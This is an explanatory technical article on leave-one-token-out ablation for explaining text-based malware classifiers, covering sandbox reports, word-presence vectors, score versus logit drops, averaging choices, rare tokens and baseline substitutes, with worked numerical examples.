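# Leave-one-token-out ablation for explaining text-based malware classifiers

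## How a classifier reads malware as text

Leave-one-token-out ablation is a way to find which words a text classifier relies on. An analyst takes a document the classifier has scored, removes one word, scores the document again and notes how much the score drops. The analyst repeats this for every word in many documents, then ranks the words by their average drop. In malware detection, the documents are descriptions of computer programs, and the classifier estimates how likely each program is to be malware, software written to harm a computer or its owner. There seems to be no standard paper on using this exact procedure on malware text, but researchers have studied similar methods under the names leave-one-out, occlusion, erasure and feature ablation.

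### Sandbox reports

A program is a file of machine instructions, so a text classifier needs a text that represents it. The text might be a list of readable strings extracted from the file, an analyst's written description or, in a newer case, the description of a tool offered to an AI agent. That description can itself be malicious. To record what a program does, analysts run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that logs its actions.

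Andam, Grant and Kaabouch (2026), in *What Malware Actually Does*, describe a typical sandbox setup. They run each program in CAPEv2, an open-source sandbox, inside a virtual machine running Windows 10. They turned off Microsoft's antivirus software and left the network connected so that attempts to contact outside servers would leave a trace. The system restores a clean copy of the machine before every run. The sandbox outputs a report in JSON, a text format built from labelled fields. The report covers the processes the program started, the files it touched, its changes to the registry (the Windows database of settings), its network connections and its calls to the Windows API, the set of functions programs use to access the operating system's services.

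A report can only contain what happened during the run, and some malware checks its surroundings and quits. Andam and colleagues began with 8,047 programs and kept 2,516 after discarding every report that showed fewer than two different API functions. Such reports give a method that removes words one at a time very little to test. The filter kept 61 of 65 samples from the Vidar family and none of the 200 from the Phorpiex family.

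Sandboxes also word the same event differently. Jindal, Salls and colleagues (2019), in *Neurlux*, ran the same programs through two sandboxes and found registry keys that began with "hkcu" in one set of reports and "hkey_current_user" in the other. The two prefixes mean the same thing, but a classifier's training data may include only one of them, so a ranked word list depends on the sandbox as well as the model.

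### From a report to ones and zeros

Here is an invented excerpt, tidier than a real one:

```
"api": "CreateFileW", "path": "C:\Users\ana\AppData\update.exe"
"api": "RegSetValueExW", "key": "Software\Microsoft\Windows\CurrentVersion\Run"
"api": "CreateFileW", "path": "C:\Users\ana\AppData\notes.txt"
```

A token is one unit of text that the classifier reads. Splitting the excerpt at spaces and punctuation, but keeping file names whole, gives 24 tokens, 16 of them different. The classifier recognises only the tokens on a fixed list, its vocabulary. Suppose that the vocabulary has eight entries. The excerpt then becomes a word-presence vector, a list of eight ones and zeros recording which of those tokens occur:

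| AppData | CreateFileW | DeleteFileW | InternetOpenW | RegSetValueExW | Run | Temp | update.exe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The encoding loses much of the original text. It omits 11 of the 16 different tokens because they are outside the vocabulary, and it records CreateFileW with a single 1 even though the token occurs twice. It also discards token order, so it no longer shows that RegSetValueExW (a function that writes to the registry) was acting on Run (a key that lists programs to start at login), which is probably the fact an analyst would care about most.

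In exchange, the format gives removal a clear definition. Removing a token means changing its 1 to a 0, which deletes all its occurrences at once. This edits only the report of what the program did, without running the program again.

David and Netanyahu (2017), in *DeepSign*, built an early system on this format. They explain the idea with a vocabulary of the 5,000 most frequent words, but the system used 20,000. Its input was the raw text of reports from Cuckoo, the sandbox from which CAPEv2 descends. They left the field labels in on purpose, expecting the neural network to learn to ignore them. They filtered out only the words that appeared in every file, since those cannot help to tell files apart. They would probably have filtered out the token "api" in the excerpt for this reason. Rosenberg, Sicard and David (2019), in *End-to-End Deep Neural Networks and Transfer Learning*, used the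 same method with the 50,000 most frequent words.

DeepSign sorts malware into six families, and the network of Rosenberg and colleagues predicts whether Russian or Chinese developers wrote it. Each reached 98.6% accuracy on its own task. Neither separates malware from ordinary software, so a word ranking from either would show only what distinguishes one group of malware from another.

### Models that keep the order of the words

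Jindal and colleagues object that a bag of words, meaning any representation that keeps words but not their order, ignores context. Their system, Neurlux, strips the brackets out of the report and processes the remaining text as a sequence, using the 10,000 most common words. It turns each word into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers that training adjusts so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. Further layers detect short local patterns, carry information forwards and backwards along the sequence, and weight some words more heavily than others. The output is a number between 0 (benign) and 1 (malicious).

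In tests by Jindal and colleagues, Neurlux, which uses word order, classified 96.8% of reports correctly, compared with 89.2% for MalDy, an earlier bag-of-words system. The two systems differ in much more than word order, because MalDy uses a different learning algorithm and Jindal and colleagues had to rebuild it without its original code. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrower gap on a different collection of programs. Neurlux caught 92.5% of malware, and *Trident*'s own bag-style model, an ensemble of decision trees, caught 91.3%. Neurlux also raised fewer false alarms, on 1.0% of benign programs instead of 2.5%. The bag-style model kept a little context, because its entries were pairs of label and value, such as "modules_loaded" with "kernel32.dll". Even so, word presence alone seems to provide most of the information a classifier needs, which makes the word-presence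 vector reasonable to study.

*Nebula* (Trizna, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) processes the text more carefully before it reaches the model. It keeps only the fields on API calls, files, network connections and the registry, and replaces values that are nearly unique to one run, such as IP addresses and file hashes, with general placeholders. Without this filtering, the model's F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed malware and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) fell from 0.99 on held-out training data to 0.75 on reports collected three months later. With the filtering, it fell from 0.98 to 0.91.

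Even the filtered reports contain about 2.5 million different tokens. Nebula keeps the 50,000 most common in its vocabulary and replaces the rest with one shared marker. The model is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It receives the first 512 tokens of each report as embeddings combined with information about their position. Tokens after the 512th cannot affect the result, so any attribution method should give them a score of exactly zero.

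What counts as a token depends on the tokenizer. Trizna and colleagues tried splitting at white space, which keeps "kernel32.getprocaddress" in one piece, and byte-pair encoding, which builds its vocabulary from frequent fragments and breaks the same name into parts such as "kernel32." and "getproc". The two performed about equally well, but they are quite different for ablation, since removing one byte-pair token may leave half a function name behind. In a model that reads tokens in order, the same word can also occur at position 12 and again at position 300, so there is no single entry to switch off for each word, as there is in a word-presence vector.

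A prompted language model needs no vocabulary built for malware and no training on labelled reports. Saul and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro whole behaviour reports and asked it to label each one True (malicious) or False (benign) and explain its verdict in detail. On 500 malicious and 500 benign reports, Gemini caught 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the benign programs, which is far too many for practical use when most files are harmless. Their full system, Trident, therefore takes a majority vote among Gemini's verdict, a set of detection rules that Gemini wrote earlier, and a conventional classifier that examines the file without running it.

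The written explanation doesn't replace word-by-word ablation, because it lists behaviours that sound suspicious without any check of whether the verdict would change if they were removed. Gemini flagged one benign program and cited its changes to the computer's internet proxy settings as one reason. Saul and colleagues had Gemini turn that behaviour into a rule, and the rule matched 158 of 7,006 benign programs. This showed that the behaviour was a poor sign of malware, but not how much it had affected the original verdict.

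### Scores and logits

Ablation needs a number that can fall. The usual one is the score, the classifier's predicted probability that a document describes malware. Most classifiers compute it in two steps, and the simplest kind, logistic regression, shows both of them. Write $x_i$ for the entry of the word-presence vector that belongs to token $i$, $w_i$ for the weight that training has given to that token, and $b$ for a constant. The model first adds up

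$$z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i .$$

The sum $z$ is the logit. It can be any number, positive or negative, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1 to give the score $p$:

$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

Suppose the tokens in the excerpt have the weights 0.5 (AppData), 0.1 (CreateFileW), 1.0 (RegSetValueExW), 2.0 (Run) and 0.4 (update.exe), and $b$ is −2. The logit is then 2.0 and the score is 0.88. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a much longer calculation, but it normally turns the logit into a score in the same way. With more than two classes, as in DeepSign, there is one logit for each class, and a related function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

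The sigmoid is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends, so the score drop that ablation measures depends on where the logit starts as well as how far it falls. If the logit falls from 2 to 0, the score drops from 0.88 to 0.50. If it falls from 6 to 4, the change in evidence is the same size, but the score only drops from 0.998 to 0.982, which is about 25 times less.

To turn a score into a verdict, someone has to choose a threshold. In security the threshold is often high, to limit false alarms. The conventional classifier inside Trident normally counts a file as malicious only if it scores above 0.983. At that setting, a fall from 0.99 to 0.97 reverses the verdict, but a fall from 0.90 to 0.50 does not change it because both scores are below the threshold.

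### One verdict or a whole dataset

An attribution is a number assigned to a token for its part in a prediction. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, define the explanation of a single prediction as a list of such numbers, one for each entry of the input. This is a local explanation. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, and can be built by combining many local ones, as van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) did for ordinary text classifiers in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, point out that adding up a word's attributions favours common words, because their small random values accumulate, while dividing the sum by the number of occurrences can rank a word that appeared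 only once above all others.

Trizna and colleagues produced both local and global explanations for Nebula, using gradients instead of removing tokens. Their local explanation covers one report, on a trojan called Urelas, and highlights words such as "windows", "temp" and "read" in a passage about file operations. Their global explanation draws on 1,000 reports per class. In the malware list, two tokens score far higher than the rest. "advapi32", a Windows library that programs use for privileges and services, among other things, has an importance of 1.00 and "readfile" has 0.65, while the third entry has only 0.07. The list for benign software consists mostly of hexadecimal numbers.

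Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of explanation methods in computer security, distinguish the people who use a model from the people who design it. A malware analyst investigating an alert is a user and mainly needs the local explanation, which shows why the model flagged this file. The global list then helps the analyst check whether the model regularly relies on the word behind the alert or did so only in this report. A developer looking for faults in the model mainly needs the global list, where an entry such as a row of hexadecimal numbers deserves a closer look.

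Such entries are not always mistakes. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked their inputs by multiplying and summing weights through the network, and they too found arbitrary-looking hexadecimal values near the top. These values were the size of a file section that held encrypted malicious code, and that size identified one malware family. Developers seem to get less help from the research than analysts do. Of the studies that Nadeem and colleagues reviewed, 58% aimed to assist users and 22.3% to support designers. Attackers can also learn from explanations, which is a reason to be careful about who sees them.

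The choice of method also depends on how much access the analyst has to the model. White-box methods, including those based on gradients, need the model's internal parameters. Black-box methods, including word removal, need only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs. Warnecke and colleagues say that only black-box methods work for auditing someone else's service remotely, but warn that these methods can miss information that the parameters would provide. They add that a stand-alone malware detector usually computes its predictions and explanations in the same place, so the people who run it can often use either kind. Even with full access, gradient-based methods don't suit an ensemble of decision trees, because it has no useful gradient.

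A service like Gemini, as Saul and colleagues prompted it, is at the other extreme because it returns only True or False, with no score. Removing one word from a long report will usually leave the answer at True, so the measured drop is zero whether or not the word influenced the classification. If the answers vary from run to run, an analyst could repeat each query many times and use the share of True answers as a rough score, but this would greatly increase the number of queries.

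## Scoring a word by removing it and averaging the drop

If a classifier returns a score, an analyst can measure a word's effect on it directly. All this takes is a collection of documents and a way to submit inputs. The documents don't need labels. For a model that reads word-presence vectors, the procedure fits in a few lines:

```
for each document x:
    full = score(x)
    for each token j present in x:
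        y = copy of x with entry j set to 0
        drop = full - score(y)
        add drop to the list drops[j]

for each token j with at least one drop:
    average[j] = mean of drops[j]

sort the tokens by average[j], highest first
```

The inner loop skips tokens that the document doesn't contain, because there is nothing to remove. It restores each token before removing the next, so every altered copy differs from the original in exactly one entry. The model stays the same throughout.

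Write $f(x)$ for the score of document $x$, and $x_{j\to 0}$ for the same document with the entry for token $j$ set to 0. The single-document drop is

$$d_j(x) = f(x) - f(x_{j\to 0}) .$$

If $X_j$ is the set of documents that contain token $j$, and $n_j$ is how many there are, the average drop is

$$\bar{d}_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \in X_j} d_j(x) .$$

A positive drop means that the token pushed the score towards malware, and a negative drop means that the score rose without the token, so the token counted as evidence that the program is benign. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) uses the same convention for ordinary text under the name "leave-one-out".

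### Three reports worked through

Take a logistic regression with four tokens, A to D, where each letter stands for 1 if the token is present and 0 if not:

$$z = -2 + 2A + 2B + C - D .$$

Report 1 contains A, B and C, report 2 contains only A, and report 3 contains C and D.

| Report | Logit | Score | Drop for A | Drop for B | Drop for C | Drop for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A, B, C) | 3 | 0.953 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.072 | – |
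| 2 (A) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.381 | – | – | – |
| 3 (C, D) | −2 | 0.119 | – | – | 0.072 | −0.150 |
| **Average drop** | | | **0.301** | **0.222** | **0.072** | **−0.150** |

Removing A from report 1 lowers the logit from 3 to 1 and the score from 0.953 to 0.731, a drop of 0.222. In report 2, the logit drops by the same amount, from 0 to −2, but the score falls from 0.500 to 0.119, a drop of 0.381. The average drop for A is 0.301.

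A and B have the same weight in the model, but A ranks higher. B appears only in a report where A and C already push the score close to its maximum, so removing B makes less difference. If report 2 had contained B instead of A, the two averages would have been swapped, with B at 0.301 and A at 0.222. The average drop depends on the documents as well as the model, so the ranking can change with a new collection even if the classifier stays the same.

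The drops in the logit are 2 for both A and B, 1 for C and −1 for D. These are the model's weights, which anyone with access to a logistic regression can read without removing any tokens. In a neural network, tokens can strengthen or cancel one another's effects, so even the logit drop for a given token may vary between documents.

### Score, logit or logarithm

Researchers had several ways to measure the drop well before they applied the idea to neural networks that read text. In *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) explained a prediction by comparing it with the one the model would make without knowing one feature's value. They offered three measures of the difference, which subtract the probabilities, the log odds, or the log probabilities. The first gives the score drop, and the second gives the logit drop, apart from the base of the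 logarithm.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied removal to words and to the internal parts of neural networks. Their word score is probably the closest published relative of the average drop, because they too average over all the test examples that contain the word. They start from the model's loss on a document, $S(x) = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A confident, correct prediction has a loss near zero. They then measure how much the loss grows, relative to where it started, when the word disappears:

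$$I_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \in X_j} \frac{S(x_{j\to 0}) - S(x)}{S(x)} .$$

(Their printed equation has the two terms of the numerator the other way round, but their tables give positive values to helpful words, which fits only the order shown here.)

Applied to the three reports, and assuming that all three describe malware, the four measures produce four different rankings:

| Average change in | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
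|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.301 | 0.222 | 0.072 | −0.150 | A, B, C, D |
| Logit | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | A and B tied, C, D |
| Logarithm of the score | 0.849 | 0.265 | 0.500 | −0.814 | A, C, B, D |
| Loss, relative to its start | 3.76 | 5.45 | 1.02 | −0.38 | B, A, C, D |

C moves ahead of B on the logarithm of the score because of report 3, where removing C lowers the score from 0.119 to 0.047. That is a small fall in probability but more than half of the original value. The relative loss puts B first because report 1 starts with a loss of only 0.049, and dividing by such a small number makes any increase look large. The score drop is most sensitive to documents with scores in the middle of the range, while the relative loss is most sensitive to documents the model already classified correctly and with confidence.

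The published word lists show the effect of this division. Li and colleagues tested three networks on sentences from film reviews. In the most accurate one, a bidirectional LSTM (a network that reads the sentence in both directions), "masterpiece" scored 104 and "wonderful" scored 9.5. If a model gives the right label a probability of 0.99, a score of 104 means that removing the word lowers that probability to about 0.35. Scores can exceed 100 but can never go below −1, because the loss cannot fall below zero.

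Li and colleagues also compared scores between networks. "Wonderful" scored 9.5 in the bidirectional LSTM, 3.3 in a one-directional LSTM and 0.7 in a simpler recurrent network. They concluded that the bidirectional model was more sensitive to words that carry sentiment. They may well be right, but a more accurate model probably also has a smaller loss on many sentences before any word is removed, which would raise its scores even if the words had the same effect on its logits.

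The score drop is the natural choice for measuring how a word affects the malware score that analysts see. The logit drop is better for finding out what the model has learned, since it doesn't shrink when other evidence has already pushed the score close to 0 or 1. If a service returns only scores, an analyst can still calculate the logit from them, as long as the service doesn't round too much. A score rounded to 1.00, for example, has an infinite logit. It seems sensible to report both averages, because a token with a large logit drop and a small score drop is one that the model has learned to rely on but rarely needs in these documents.

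### One occurrence or all of them

In a word-presence vector, changing a 1 to a 0 deletes every occurrence of a token. A model that reads words in order leaves the analyst with a choice. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, defined a Replace-1 score for the token at position $i$ of a text with $n$ tokens:

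$$\text{R1S}(x_i) = F(x_1, \ldots, x_i, \ldots, x_n) - F(x_1, \ldots, x_i', \ldots, x_n) .$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, and $x_i'$ is the marker the model uses for words outside its vocabulary. Gao and colleagues motivate the formula with calculus. For a small change in the input, the output changes by roughly the slope multiplied by the size of the input change. Someone without access to the model's internals cannot compute the slope, so they measure the change in output directly.

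The Replace-1 score replaces the word, which keeps the text at its original length. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* deletes the word instead, so every later word moves up one place. For a model that uses position, the two methods produce different inputs. Which replacement is best for a missing word is a separate question.

Both versions remove a single occurrence, which matters for sandbox reports because the same words recur in them. If "kernel32.dll" occurs at ten positions, replacing one of them leaves nine, and all ten drops may be close to zero even though the classifier relies on the name. Averaging those ten values would not recover the effect of removing every occurrence. To match the single-document drop of a word-presence vector, the analyst has to replace all ten at once and count the result as one drop.

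### What to do with negative drops

Some attribution tools discard the sign before averaging. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the default in the popular SHAP software, which scores each feature by its Shapley value, the feature's average effect over all the orders in which features could be added. In the three-report example, discarding the sign would move D (0.150) above C (0.072). The list would then show which tokens affect the score most, but not whether they make a program look malicious or harmless.

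The signed average can also hide a token's effect. A token that raises the score by 0.2 in half of its documents and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half has a signed average of zero but an absolute average of 0.2. A large gap between the two averages is worth checking because it means the token's effect depends on what else is in the document. However, the absolute average of an irrelevant token never quite reaches zero, because small accidental changes in the score add up instead of canceling out as they do in the signed average.

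*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) scores each passage in a language model's prompt by removing it and measuring the fall in the log-probability of the model's response. It then sets negative values to zero and converts the rest into shares of the total. Setting negative values to zero works for finding which passages supported an answer, but in a malware classifier it would erase all the evidence that a file is benign.

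Negative scores also help find mistakes. Li and colleagues listed the words whose removal most improved the prediction for a sentence. One was "skip", with a score of −0.83, in a favourable review that told readers to skip work to see the film. The network had apparently learned that "skip" belongs in bad reviews. A malware analyst can investigate a false alarm in a similar way by looking at the tokens with the largest positive drops, which are the ones that made a harmless program look dangerous.

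The meaning of the sign also depends on which probability the analyst tracks. Many studies of text classifiers track the confidence in the predicted class instead of the probability of one fixed class. In report 3, the model predicts "benign" with a confidence of 0.881, and removing C raises this confidence to 0.953. C therefore has a drop of −0.072 in report 3 and +0.072 in report 1, so its average is zero even though the model treats it as evidence of malware in both reports. With only two classes, it is safer to use the malware score for every document.

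### Which documents to average over

An analyst who wants to know what triggers detections may prefer to average over malware alone, because including benign software can dilute a strong token's average drop. For example, a token with a weight of 2 might occur in one malware report, where it produces a drop of 0.381, and in nine benign reports with logits of −8. Removing it from a benign report changes the score by only 0.0003, since the score was already almost zero. The average over all ten is 0.038, a tenth of the figure for malware, although the model gives the token the same weight everywhere. Measuring drops in the logit instead avoids most of this problem.

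Van der Linden and colleagues describe the hidden assumption that a feature has a similar effect wherever it occurs. They also rank features separately for each class, grouping examples by the class the model predicts. In malware detection, this includes false alarms in the malware ranking and leaves out malware that the classifier missed. Grouping by the true label does the opposite. A developer trying to reduce false alarms would want a separate group for benign programs with high malware scores.

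Another option is to divide by the number of documents in the whole collection, counting a drop of zero wherever the token is absent. With $N$ documents in total, this gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x \in X_j} d_j(x) = \frac{n_j}{N}\,\bar{d}_j ,$$

which is the average drop multiplied by the share of documents that contain the token. This rewards frequency. In a collection of 10,000 reports, a token that occurs in 9,000 of them with an average drop of 0.01 gets 0.009. A token that occurs in 200 of them with an average drop of 0.40 gets 0.008 and ranks below it. That order is correct if the question is which token accounts for more of the classifier's output overall, but it is misleading if the question is which word is the stronger sign of malware when it appears.

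The two approaches can produce very different word lists. Mor and colleagues ranked words for a classifier that separates spam from genuine reviews of toys. Their local scores came from Anchor, a method that keeps one word in place, randomly replaces others and checks whether the verdict stays the same. When they ranked words by the square root of the number of times Anchor marked them as decisive, the list for genuine reviews began with "not", "but", "it" and "the". When they divided by the number of occurrences, it began with "narrower", "tipping" and "expanding". Neither list is much help for understanding the classifier, although "disappointment" and "broke" were in the top ten of the frequency-based list.

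Tests of summed and averaged word scores have given conflicting results. Van der Linden and colleagues scored the words in each document with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the document. They combined these local scores into global rankings, removed words from each document in ranked order, and tracked how fast the model's confidence fell. The ranking based on sums did only slightly better than removing words at random, while the ranking based on averages did much better. In the experiments by Mor and colleagues, the average performed worst.

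The difference in the tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Van der Linden and colleagues removed the same number of words from every document. If a document didn't contain a rare word at the top of the list, they removed the next word on the list instead. Mor and colleagues removed only the top 20 words on the global list, so a document that contained none of them stayed unchanged. When those 20 words are rare, most documents contain none of them, so the average was bound to do badly on this test.

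Classifiers that sort malware into families, as DeepSign does, raise a further problem because a word may point strongly to one family and mean nothing for the others. Van der Linden and colleagues tried reducing the importance of words whose attributions are spread over many classes. This worked better than the plain average on newsgroup posts with 20 topics, but slightly worse on sentences labeled only positive or negative. A plain malware-or-benign classifier would probably gain little from it.

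Any single average can also hide a token that is decisive in a few documents. Okeson and colleagues studied this with a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by mean absolute attribution but was among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a lower mean (0.43 versus 0.73) but was in the top three for 34%. A token that identifies one malware family would probably follow the same pattern as capital gains, with large drops in a small share of the reports.

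Okeson and colleagues then showed four such rankings to seven people who build machine-learning models, and five used disagreements between the rankings as a starting point for finding problems. One participant used the top-three ranking to find a group of patients in a medical dataset with implausibly low blood pressure, which was probably a data error. The participants also worried that comparing several lists would take too long. For word removal, the extra lists need no new predictions because the analyst has already stored the drops for each document.

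### Rare tokens

If a token occurs in only one document, its average drop is the drop in that document. Running the model again gives the same result, but it is little help in predicting the token's drop in other documents. As A showed, the same token can have a drop of 0.222 in one report and 0.381 in another.

When a vocabulary contains thousands of rare tokens, some will have large average drops by luck. Suppose 10,000 irrelevant tokens occur in one document each, and their drops follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest drop will typically be near 0.39. A token with a dependable average drop of 0.20 over 100 documents would rank below about 230 of these tokens. If the irrelevant tokens had also occurred in 100 documents each, their averages would have a standard deviation of only 0.01, and almost certainly none would come close to 0.20.

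Limiting the vocabulary to the most common words excludes many values specific to a single sandbox run. However, developers normally build the vocabulary from the training data, and a token that is common there may occur only once or twice in the smaller collection used for ablation.

The simplest remedy is a minimum count. Mor and colleagues left out words that occurred fewer than five times and found that this saved considerable time with a negligible loss of quality. Five is a convention, and there is no reason to expect it to suit every collection. For word-presence vectors, the minimum should apply to the number of documents containing the word, since ten occurrences in one report still produce only one drop.

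A bootstrap interval gives a better idea of how far to trust each average. The analyst draws $n_j$ drops at random with replacement from the token's list and calculates their mean. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the means form the interval. This too needs no new predictions.

A token with drops of 0.60, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 in five documents has an average drop of 0.14, which might put it high on the list. But its bootstrap interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.37. The lower end is so small because about a third of the bootstrap samples don't include the 0.60. Ranking tokens by the lower end of the interval would move this one well down.

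The minimum count is still needed with the bootstrap. B has only one drop, so every draw returns 0.222 and the interval has zero width, which makes the least certain average in the example look certain. Resampling whole documents instead of one token's drops reveals the problem, because about 30% of the resamples of the three reports contain no B.

Sandbox reports on malware from one family can be nearly identical, so a token that occurs in 61 reports on the Vidar family would easily pass a minimum count and have a narrow confidence interval, even though all the evidence comes from one family. Resampling families instead of reports gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty. Printing the number of families next to the number of documents also helps.

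Even if 95% intervals work exactly as intended, about 1,250 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 will have intervals that lie entirely above the true value. The intervals also treat the model as fixed. A network learns how to treat a rare token from very few training examples, and if those examples all happened to be malware, the token may get a large weight that another training set would not have given it. The ablation result then correctly describes this model but is poor evidence about malware in general.

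### Leaving out training examples and retraining

Several other techniques have similar names. In leave-one-out cross-validation, a developer holds back one training document, trains the model on the rest and tests it on the one held back. This estimates the model's accuracy and does not score individual words. Training data attribution identifies which training documents led to a prediction by working out how the output would change if the model had been trained without them.

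*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) applies leave-one-out to the tokens of a language model's prompt, citing Li and colleagues for the idea, and treats the removal of training examples as a separate problem that allows similar mathematics. For a malware classifier, removing a token might show that "RegSetValueExW" raised the score of one report, while removing training examples might show that the classifier would never have learned to use that token without a particular group of trojans.

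Retraining a model without a feature is easy to confuse with ablation. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 explanation methods by how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they examine and how they summarise the result. Occlusion is the closest of these to the single-document drop, because it replaces a feature with zeros and measures the change in one prediction. The paper uses "feature ablation" for training a separate model without the feature and comparing the two models' errors over a whole dataset. Other papers use the same name for removal without retraining, so it is worth checking which method a study used.

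Covert and colleagues also list permutation tests, which keep the trained model but shuffle a feature's values among the documents and measure how much the errors increase. Unlike the average drop, this requires true labels. Shuffling also adds a token to some documents while removing it from others.

Retraining can change which inputs matter most to a model. Li and colleagues represented each word as a list of 50 numbers and set one position to zero at a time. In models trained on GloVe, a common set of word representations, position 31 was by far the most important for almost every task. When they removed that position and retrained, position 26 became the most important. When they removed both and retrained, performance did not fall. Erasure had correctly identified the number the original model relied on, but a retrained model could do without it because other positions carried enough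 of the same information. Similarly, a malware classifier retrained without its top-ranked word could rely on other words and perform just as well.

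## What takes the removed word's place

Most classifiers can't leave part of their input blank, so an analyst who removes a word has to put something else in its place. This substitute is called the baseline, and the drop in the classifier's score depends on which one the analyst uses. Ideally, the baseline marks the word as absent and adds no other information, but how closely it can meet this ideal depends on the input format.

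### Ones and zeros

In a word-presence vector, 0 already means that a word is absent, so changing a word's entry from 1 to 0 removes the word and still gives the model a valid input. The training data contain far more zeros than ones because most reports use only a small part of the vocabulary.

Some tools for tabular data instead replace a removed feature with its mean. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) does this with medical data. The mean works badly when a feature records whether a word is present. A token found in 70% of reports would get the value 0.7, which no real report has. A decision tree that splits at 0.5 would treat 0.7 as present, so its score would not drop, however much it relied on the token.

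### TF-IDF weights

Many text classifiers use weights in place of ones and zeros. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives a word more weight if it is frequent in the document and rare in the collection. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, give the normalised version:

$$\phi_j = \frac{m_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2 v_k^2}}, \qquad v_j = \ln\frac{N+1}{N_j+1} + 1 .$$

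Here $m_j$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs in the document, $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, and $N_j$ is the number of those documents that contain the word. The denominator scales every document's vector to length 1. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), this scaling is the default in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library.

Since every word contributes to the denominator, removing one changes the weights of all the others. Suppose a report contains only "temp" and "run", and $m_j v_j$ is 3 for "temp" and 4 for "run". The vector's length before scaling is 5, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.8. The classifier's logit is −3 + 1 × temp + 5 × run.

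| | temp | run | Logit | Score | Drop for "temp" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.832 | – |
| "temp" set to zero | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.101 |
| "temp" set to zero, vector rescaled | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.881 | −0.049 |

Without rescaling, "temp" looks like evidence of malware, which fits its positive weight in the model. With rescaling, it looks like evidence that the program is benign, because removing it raises the weight of "run", a much stronger sign of malware.

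The rescaled figure shows what the complete system would output if the word were missing from the text. The unrescaled figure isolates the word's own contribution, but it relies on a vector of length 0.8, while every training vector had length 1. An analyst who deletes the word from the text and runs the whole pipeline gets the first figure, while one who edits the vector gets the second. The two analysts could easily disagree about the sign of the word's effect without noticing that they had used different methods.

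In a long report the effect is much smaller. Removing a token that accounts for 1% of the squared length raises the other weights by only about 0.5%. Mardaoui and Garreau studied LIME, which removes many words at once and can change the denominator a lot.

### Models that read tokens in order

*A Sea of Words* points out that, for a TF-IDF model, replacing a word with one outside the vocabulary is the same as deleting it. In a sequence model, the two can give different results, and there are several other ways to replace the word.

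Deletion moves every later token up one position and can also bring in new text. Nebula reads only the first 512 tokens of a report, so deleting one of them adds the 513th to the input. If the analyst deletes ten occurrences of "kernel32.dll", up to ten new tokens enter, and the drop in score combines their effect with that of losing the old ones.

A zero embedding replaces the list of numbers that represents the token with zeros, which keeps the length and the positions the same. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) found that this is not enough in Transformers that average over all positions before classifying, because the zeroed position still counts towards the average unless the analyst excludes it there as well.

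The word "zero" can also mislead. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) uses "zero" for the padding token, which is added to short texts to bring them up to a fixed length. This token is number 0 in the vocabulary, but its embedding need not be all zeros.

The unknown token appears in the training data of a model like Nebula, because it replaces every token outside the vocabulary. But it indicates that a rare token was present, not that nothing was there. If malware uses more random file names than ordinary software does, the model may associate the unknown token with malware, and replacing a neutral word with it could then raise the score.

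Some language models, such as BERT, learn by predicting hidden words, and a mask token marks each gap. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses this token as its baseline because its model learned to fill masks at every position. The paper warns that autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, have no trained equivalent, and that zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs to them. By contrast, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) recommends a mask token for large language models to avoid unfamiliar inputs. The first paper's position seems more convincing, since a model must learn in training that a token means "no information".

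The choice of replacement also affected the results of a small experiment in *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026). The experiment kept the words that an attribution method had ranked highest, removed the rest, and checked whether the kept words preserved the prediction better than random selections of the same size. With GPT-2, an autoregressive model, the top-ranked words did better 59.8% of the time when the other words were deleted, but only 12.9% when they were replaced with the unknown token and 13.4% when they were replaced with padding.

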